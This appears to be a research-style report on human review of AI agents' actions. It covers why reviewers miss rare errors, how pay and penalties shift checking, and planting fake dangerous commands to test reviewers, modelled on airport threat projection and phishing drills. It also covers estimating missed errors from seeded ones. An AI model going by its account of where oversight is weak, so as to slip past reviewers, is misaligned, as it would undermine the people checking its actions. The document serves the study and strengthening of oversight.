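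Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so people can apparently adjust to a reliable AI without it. They may have required more evidence before contradicting the AI or looked less carefully at images it had marked, and either would matter when people approve agents' actions. But the task was a visual search, and even the most accurate version of the AI was wrong about one image in 20, which is 50 times as often as one in a thousand.

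## What reviewers are paid, told and warned about

When errors are rare, a reviewer who checks every action spends nearly all of that time confirming that the agent was right. Whether people check depends partly on what they gain by checking and what they lose by missing an error. It also depends on whether they expect errors, which an experiment's instructions can change.

### What different payments reward

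The simplest scheme is flat pay. In most of the studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people received $4 for about 20 minutes of solving mazes with an AI's help, however many they got right. Checking the AI's answers earned them nothing extra, and anyone who skipped it finished sooner.

Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for high-quality feedback on plans. The bonus rewarded careful reading, but it also gave people a reason to criticise even sound plans. All four groups could earn it, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it may have raised both catches and false alarms.

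The browser game about approving commands deducted points for both wrong approvals and wrong denials, and froze for a couple of seconds after each mistake. According to scalex.dev, 32.9% of plays ended with a negative score. An early version had lopsided scoring that players could exploit. When the game's author, Wirbelwind, announced it in the forum post *Continue?*, a player replied that denying every request as fast as possible earned a perfect score for requests processed. Wirbelwind then changed the scoring.

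Pay per item rewards speed most directly, because every minute spent checking one item is a minute not spent on the next.

### When a reviewer gains by not checking

Suppose a reviewer earns 25 cents per item. Approving an item without checking it takes 30 seconds, and a proper check takes another two minutes. A reviewer who checks nothing gets through 120 items an hour and earns $30, while one who checks every item gets through 24 and earns $6. Each check takes as long as approving four more items unchecked, so it costs the reviewer $1.

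If a check always finds the error when there is one, the income lost for each error caught depends only on how common errors are:

| Share of items that are faulty | Checks per error caught | Income lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $2 |
| 10% | 10 | $10 |
| 1% | 100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,000 |

A $5 bonus for each catch would make checking worthwhile in a typical laboratory experiment, where half the items are faulty. If one item in a thousand were faulty, the reviewer would lose money by checking unless the bonus was more than $1,000.

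Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 items, a reviewer who approves everything is right 999 times, and checking adds only one more correct item. To make up for the income a reviewer loses by checking, the employer would have to pay about $1,000 for every correct item. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

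Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate accuracy-based pay rules may cost less, but the pay they require still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Their proof covers payment for correct results but not for catching errors. A $1,000 bonus for each real error caught would cost the employer only $1 per item on average. But the reviewer would work for about 42 hours between bonuses, and someone would have to confirm that each reported error was real.

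Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, a $20 bonus makes each check worth $1 on average, even if the agent itself almost never fails. Reviewers can't know in advance which items have planted errors, so they have a financial reason to check them all. The researchers assumed in their tests that workers respond to pay as the model predicts, so the tests don't show that real reviewers would.

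An employer could also reward the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a reward that rises with the amount of verification. It finds that the reward makes unchecked delegation less attractive but helps some workers more than others. Checking is hard to measure, though, because software can record whether a reviewer opened a screenshot but not whether they looked at the date.

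A cheaper, partial check may be worthwhile when a full one isn't. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. At the study's prices, one lookup would pay for itself if more than about 1.6% of drafts were faulty, compared with 4.5% for checking every line.

### Making misses cost more

Penalties can also change how much evidence a reviewer needs before rejecting an item. For a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and one faulty item in 1,000, the best-criterion formula gives these results:

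| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Catch rate | False alarms per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.7% | under 0.01 |
| 10 times | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 44% | 16 |
| 999 times | 84% | 159 |

Treating a missed error as 999 times worse than a false rejection fully offsets the rarity of errors, but the reviewer then rejects nearly one in six sound items. That may be worth it for commands that could destroy a company's data, but hardly for restaurant bookings.

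The size of the penalties matters as well as their ratio. Fines of $10 for a miss and one cent for a false alarm have roughly the right ratio. But for the reviewer paid per item, a check that removes a one-in-1,000 risk of a $10 fine saves an average of one cent and costs $1, so the reviewer would still earn more by not checking.

### Do rewards improve detection?

The early evidence came from Vasconcelos et al.'s maze experiments. Participants chose the correct exit from four, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was wrong about one time in five. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the easier ones. A wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so highlighting made the AI's answer much easier to check in a large maze. Routes described in words ("left, up, right") took more work to check,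 and people accepted more wrong answers.

The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. To test the effect of the benefit, they had each of 114 people work on hard mazes at two pay rates, 1 cent and 50 cents per correct solution. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, but each person saw only about two wrong suggestions per rate. A maze also always has an answer that anyone can find with enough effort.

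Verifying facts is less predictable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had been unsure about these sentences. Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right.

| Help from the AI fact-checker | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
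|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A third group also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, and the bonus did not stop them from following the fact-checker when it was wrong. People seemed to work more slowly when they could earn the bonus, which suggests they tried harder without getting better results. The 80% target was well above average accuracy, so some may have thought they couldn't reach it. A bonus can't help much if people don't know how to find the error, which was also the main difficulty for many of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers.

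Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested bonuses for working independently. They began with a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the task takes effort worth 1 penny. A reviewer is then better off accepting the AI's answer, even if their own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right. Adding a 6-pence penalty for wrong answers halves that margin.

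In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. The maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p for any correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for a correct answer of one's own | 13.0% | 63.2% |
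| 3p, plus 6p for a correct answer of one's own when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer answers directly, but accuracy hardly changed, partly because some people chose to "solve" the task and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Entered answers that matched the AI's were most common with the bonus that applied to every photograph, although some must have been honest agreement.

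Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy. But the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally give a t-value of about 0.5 for two groups of 60, not the 5.04 they report. Their method of weighting participants may have made the sample seem larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing either way.

It is risky to pay reviewers of agents' actions for signs of independent judgment. Bonuses for rejecting or editing plans would produce more rejections and edits, but reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch more errors.

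### What participants infer from the study

People also take hints from the questions and instructions they are given. Ghosh and colleagues had participants rate each plan and draft twice, which may have made them suspect their first answer was wrong. Players of the browser game were told outright that some commands were threats. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did not know what the experiment measured, which probably lowered their suspicion and may be one reason they caught so few dangerous commands.

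Feedback can also reveal the design. During training, Vasconcelos et al. told participants whether their answers were right. They gave no feedback during the main test because they did not want participants' opinions of the AI to change during it. The AI made some mistakes in training, so participants began the test knowing that it was fallible. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, feedback halfway through made at least one participant suspect a trap.

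An explicit warning doesn't guarantee scepticism. Jain and colleagues told people that the fact-checker could make mistakes, asked them to be critical of it, and repeated a warning above its output. People who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. Everyone with the fact-checker received the warning, so the study can't show whether the warning helped.

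Although participants in two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2026) knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", the checking procedures they tried had no overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of an AI's suggestions, the effort required and the financial incentives in an annotation task, and found that people who were sceptical of AI detected errors better. An experiment that recruits AI enthusiasts may therefore get a different catch rate from one that recruits sceptics, even with the same instructions.

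The most realistic instruction depends on the job being simulated. An auditor's task is to find mistakes, so it is fair to ask participants playing auditors to find them. A developer answering permission prompts is trying to finish something else, so participants playing developers should have their own task to work on. They could be told roughly what users of real products know, which is that the agent usually follows instructions but can make mistakes, and asked to approve or refuse its actions as they would at work.

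Experimenters could also assign the two instructions at random. The catch rate among people told to look for errors would measure what reviewers can find when they try, and the rate among the others would be closer to what they find in practice. If the first group did much better, telling reviewers to be more alert might help, at least for a while. If both groups did badly, reviewers would need better evidence or training.

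### Does it matter who made the mistake?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece that tested whether people check an AI less carefully than a colleague. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some of them and 2 for others. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

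| Suggested mark | Average distance from fair mark, colleague label | Average distance from fair mark, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up further from the fair mark, by 22% using the adjusted difference and about 14% using the raw averages. When the mark was too lenient, thinking an AI had given it made no significant difference, but the interval was wide enough to include an effect in either direction.

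The label had less effect than the suggested mark. A teacher who changed nothing would have been three points off, and even those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were 1.38 points off on average. They could see which answers were correct, so this probably reflects reluctance to overrule the mark more than inability to spot the error. Because every teacher saw a wrong mark, the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have prevented unnecessary changes to correct marks.

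Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the marker was. Teachers who considered the AI accountable for its mark may have felt less need to correct it. But the teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after giving their own mark, so their answers may partly be justifications of that mark. The paper also contradicts itself on ability. It reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, yet attributes the harsh result to the AI label raising perceived ability.

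The wording of an AI label may also affect how many errors reviewers catch. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which about 1,200 HR and finance managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Only the stated author differed. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, those who thought an "AI employee" had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an "AI tool" had. They also placed more of the responsibility on the AI and asked for further review more often. Other managers showed little sign of an effect, and the affected group was only 23% of the sample, so the result needs repeating.

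### What reviewers have at stake

The teachers' only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and their marks affected no real student. At work, what reviewers stand to lose depends on how much of the damage falls on them. Developers who let an agent delete their own code lose that work, but an employee who lets an agent leak customer data may lose nothing if nobody traces the approval back to them.

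Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause $10,000 of damage and a check costs the reviewer $1. Checking prevents an average of $10 of damage per action, so the company would want it done. If the reviewer expects to bear only 5% of the damage, a check saves them an average of 50 cents, so they gain by skipping it.

Making reviewers legally responsible gives them a larger share of the consequences of a missed error, but only if they expect someone to enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that people can be formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine's output. The risk of losing their job can also discourage careful review, because a manager sees straight away that a reviewer is holding up work, while a missed error may take months to appear, if it ever does. Greater liability could also make reviewers reject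 sound work to protect themselves, so an employer would need to monitor the false-alarm rate too.

Experimenters can't ethically threaten participants with dismissal or a lawsuit, but they can give mistakes other consequences. They could have developers work on their own projects, with a hidden backup, or give participants money at the start and deduct some for each missed error. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, have registered a trial that varies the penalty for wrong answers under time limits. They predict that people will pay more for access to an AI as the penalty rises. If they are right, higher stakes can also make people rely on the AI more.

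## Planting errors in live work and estimating what was missed

Planting errors in reviewers' real work can show how they perform when mistakes matter, without the employer having to simulate consequences. The idea comes from radar stations, where operators spent whole shifts watching for unidentified aircraft, which were very rare. Artificial aircraft on the screen kept the operators alert and showed how many they noticed. Airports now test baggage screeners in a similar way.

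### How airports plant threats in real bags

The airport method is called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item from its library to the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener inspects the real bag again. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Screeners also learn immediately when they have missed a fictional threat.

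The software records every hit and miss, and airports often total the results every six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats were also more likely to catch the real items, so scores on the fictional threats help to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. But the scores overstate how many real threats screeners catch. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the fictional ones.

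There is less evidence that the tests make screeners better. The average score rose over the four years, but experience, training, better recruitment or familiarity with the pictures could explain the rise. The airport's two libraries had about 1,000 pictures each, with four views of every item. A screener who took the average number of tests for all four years could have seen each item about five times. Every screener took the tests, so there was no untested group for comparison.

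Some fictional threats also look out of place. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 such images, with and without the threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. In one example, a bomb was tilted in a tray where the laptop and belt lay straight. These threats were easier to spot, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that without this clue, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

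A more serious limit for anyone copying the method is that it measures only the catch rate. Screeners stop many bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the software at the airport Buser and colleagues studied did not separate these stops from false alarms, so they could not calculate sensitivity (d′). They also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fictional threat.

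### What fake phishing emails have taught employers

Many employers send staff fake scam emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message. On average, the training groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds.

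The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so a single test per person would have missed most of the employees who eventually clicked.

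Ho and colleagues' trial can't show whether the fake emails themselves keep people alert, because the control group received them too and employees knew that their employer sent such emails.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a possible harm in testing people with fake emails. The study followed 19,341 university employees through 17 rounds of tests. Of those who clicked in one round, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. But the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that clicking had no consequences. This estimate depends on a statistical model, because researchers can't randomly assign people to click.

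The effect almost disappeared when the training page appealed to emotions or rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious messages. Telling an agent's reviewer only "This was a test and nothing was deleted" may therefore be poor feedback. The message should also point to the part of the command that showed it was dangerous and explain how to report a similar one.

### Proposals for AI review

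Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed doing the same with AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI system give a wrong answer, either by editing the answer or instructing the model to mislead, and checks whether the user notices. They suggest warning users who miss the error, then sending those who keep missing errors on a course.

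ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way for organisations to make sure that human review is meaningful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers detect them and share the results anonymously with the team.

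None of these recommendations comes with results from agents in live use. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same technique, but with paid testers in a test environment.

### How a planted permission prompt could work

Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers would notice an agent trying to delete a customer database. While a developer is working, the software occasionally shows a permission prompt for a command that would delete one. The agent never proposed the command, and clicking "approve" doesn't run it.

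Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, so sending a real command and planning to cancel it in time would make the test as dangerous as the error. When errors are planted in finished work, the software has to keep the original report and restore it before anyone uses it.

Even a harmless test can be risky at the wrong time, so Hunter and colleagues suggest scheduling drills away from emergencies and, in some cases, letting users suspend them. They would keep drills out of live work entirely in fields such as nuclear command, where misleading someone is always too dangerous.

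The software should reveal the test as soon as the developer approves or refuses the command. Otherwise, a developer who approved it may rush to restore a database that was never deleted, and one who refused it may investigate the agent for a request it didn't make. After revealing the test, the software shows the agent's real request, just as the airport screener inspects the real bag again.

If the developer refuses a real command, they should see "This is a real request from the agent" and a way to report the command, not "This was not a test," which could make the command seem safe. The agent should never learn of the planted command, or it may change its work in response to an objection to a command it didn't propose.

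The log needs to label each planted command as a test, and reviewers must not see the label before they decide. Without it, an auditor could mistake a planted deletion for an incident. The ICO expects organisations to record when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and unlabelled refusals of planted commands would inflate the number of overrides recorded. To measure false alarms, the company could also have experts judge a sample of the real commands that developers refused.

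The planted commands need variety too. Developers would soon learn to recognise a single fake deletion command, and the test would then measure only their memory. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, never sent anyone the same email twice and divided employees into 30 groups to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other.

### How many tests each reviewer needs

If a reviewer catches 5 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 24% to 76%. With 50 of 100, it is 40% to 60%.

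Comparing reviewers with each other also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, after about 100 tests. Experts recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 tests on average. If the same pattern holds, scores from 20 tests would have a reliability of about 0.3, so most of the differences between people would come from chance.

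Developers may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, which would change these numbers. But they give an idea of the time involved if 2.9% of items are tests, as at Buser and colleagues' airport:

| What the reviewer checks | Items per day | Working days to reach 100 tests | Working days to reach 214 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 50 | 69 | 148 |
| Finished reports | 5 | 690 | 1,476 |

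A company can therefore score individuals who answer many prompts, but not those who review a few long reports a day. It could still estimate a team's average, though not which members need help, because testing 100 people once each gives about as precise an average as testing one person 100 times.

### The test changes what it measures

Planting errors makes them more common, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. Airports use this effect deliberately. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags, as a countermeasure to the rarity of real threats.

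For a company that tests its reviewers permanently, this is an advantage, but the results don't show how the same people would perform without the tests. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 real actions, of which 10 are faulty, and the company adds about 200 planted errors. The prevalence they experience rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. If they have a sensitivity of 2 and always adopt the criterion that minimises their total number of mistakes, the formula for the best criterion gives these results:

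| | Without planted errors | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0.7% | 18% |
| Real errors caught (out of 10) | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Sound actions rejected (out of 9,990) | 0.04 | 17 |

Real people would probably adjust less than this, so both the gain and the number of false alarms would be smaller. A company could measure the adjustment by randomly giving some teams more tests than others. If the teams with more tests catch a larger share of the planted errors, the tests are changing people's behaviour.

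Catching more planted errors doesn't guarantee that people will catch more real errors of a different kind. Developers who often see fake deletions might become more suspicious of deletions but no better at noticing a command that leaks passwords. Similarly, finding common targets didn't help people find rare ones.

We can also use the example to estimate roughly how much time the tests take. Answering 200 test prompts at 10 seconds each takes about half an hour, and investigating 17 false alarms at 10 minutes each takes almost three hours. If the tests make people spend five more seconds on every real action, that adds another 14 hours. The company would then spend about 10 hours of work for each additional error caught, which is little time to prevent a deleted database but a lot to prevent a badly chosen restaurant.

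The harm to trust is harder to estimate. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make employees anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Users of coding agents can avoid tests even more easily by turning off permission prompts. Many already do, and extra prompts that exist only to test them could persuade more people to do so. Telling staff in advance that tests happen, without saying when, would at least keep the tests from feeling like a trap. The employees in Ho and colleagues' study knew about the fake emails and had been promised that the results would not affect their jobs. Ho and colleagues also cite interviews in which staff at other organisations welcomed such emails as a chance to learn.

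### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Harlan Mills of IBM described the calculation for software bugs in 1972. If reviewers catch the same share of natural errors as of planted ones, then

total natural errors ≈ natural errors found × seeded errors planted / seeded errors found

Suppose an agent writes 400 reports, and a company plants 20 errors in them. Reviewers find 15 of the planted errors and 30 natural ones. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 natural errors, so the reviewers missed an estimated 10.

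Even if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 15 out of 20 is 53% to 89%, so the number of missed errors could range from about 4 to 26.

A difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors can matter more. If the reviewers caught natural errors at half the rate they caught planted ones, that rate was 37.5%. There were then 80 natural errors in total, and the reviewers missed 50.

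| Natural errors compared with planted ones | Catch rate for natural errors | Estimated total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth easier to find | 90% | 33 | 3 |
| Equally easy | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| Half as easy | 37.5% | 80 | 50 |
| A quarter as easy | 19% | 160 | 130 |

All four rows fit the same review results, so we can't tell from the count of planted errors which row is right. There is also no general rule for how much planted and natural errors differ in difficulty. OpenAI compared inserted and natural bugs, but we can't derive a rule from that comparison because it left out the natural bugs that nobody had caught. Software testing students at Colorado State University learn that there is no average fault, and that the faults still left late in testing are harder to find.

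The formula also assumes that reviewers can't recognise planted errors and that every natural error they report is real. If 6 of the 30 reported errors were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 40 to 32.

### Checking the estimate

The most direct check is to have experts carefully re-examine a random sample of the reports after the ordinary review. In a sample of 100 of the 400 reports, they should find two or three missed errors if the reviewers missed 10 in total, and 12 or 13 if the reviewers missed 50. These results are far enough apart to show which estimate is closer, provided the experts find nearly every error in the sample.

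Separate estimates for each kind of error also help. Suppose the 20 planted errors consisted of 16 wrong dates and 4 missing steps:

| | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | 16 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Missing steps | 4 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| **Both kinds** | 20 | 15 | 30 | 80 |

The overall counts are the same as before, but the estimate has doubled because most of the natural errors were of the kind that reviewers rarely catch. This didn't show up in the original calculation because most of the planted errors were easy to catch. But an estimate of 64 based on one planted error caught out of four is hardly better than a guess. The confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 5% to 70%, which would put the number of missing steps anywhere between 23 and 350. The company would have to plant many more errors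 of that kind to narrow the range.

A company can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same reports independently and counting the natural errors that both find. If the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's, the second caught 60% of the errors the first found. Applying that rate to all the errors gives an estimated total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult errors, because their findings will overlap too much. Errors discovered after approval, for example through customers' complaints, give a minimum for the number the reviewers missed.

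The formula is least useful when natural errors are very rare. If reviewers of 10,000 agent actions report no natural errors, the formula estimates a total of zero, however many planted errors they missed. If 20 of those actions were dangerous, reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would have about a 5% chance of missing all 20. Experts who rechecked 1,000 of the approved actions would expect to find only two of them.
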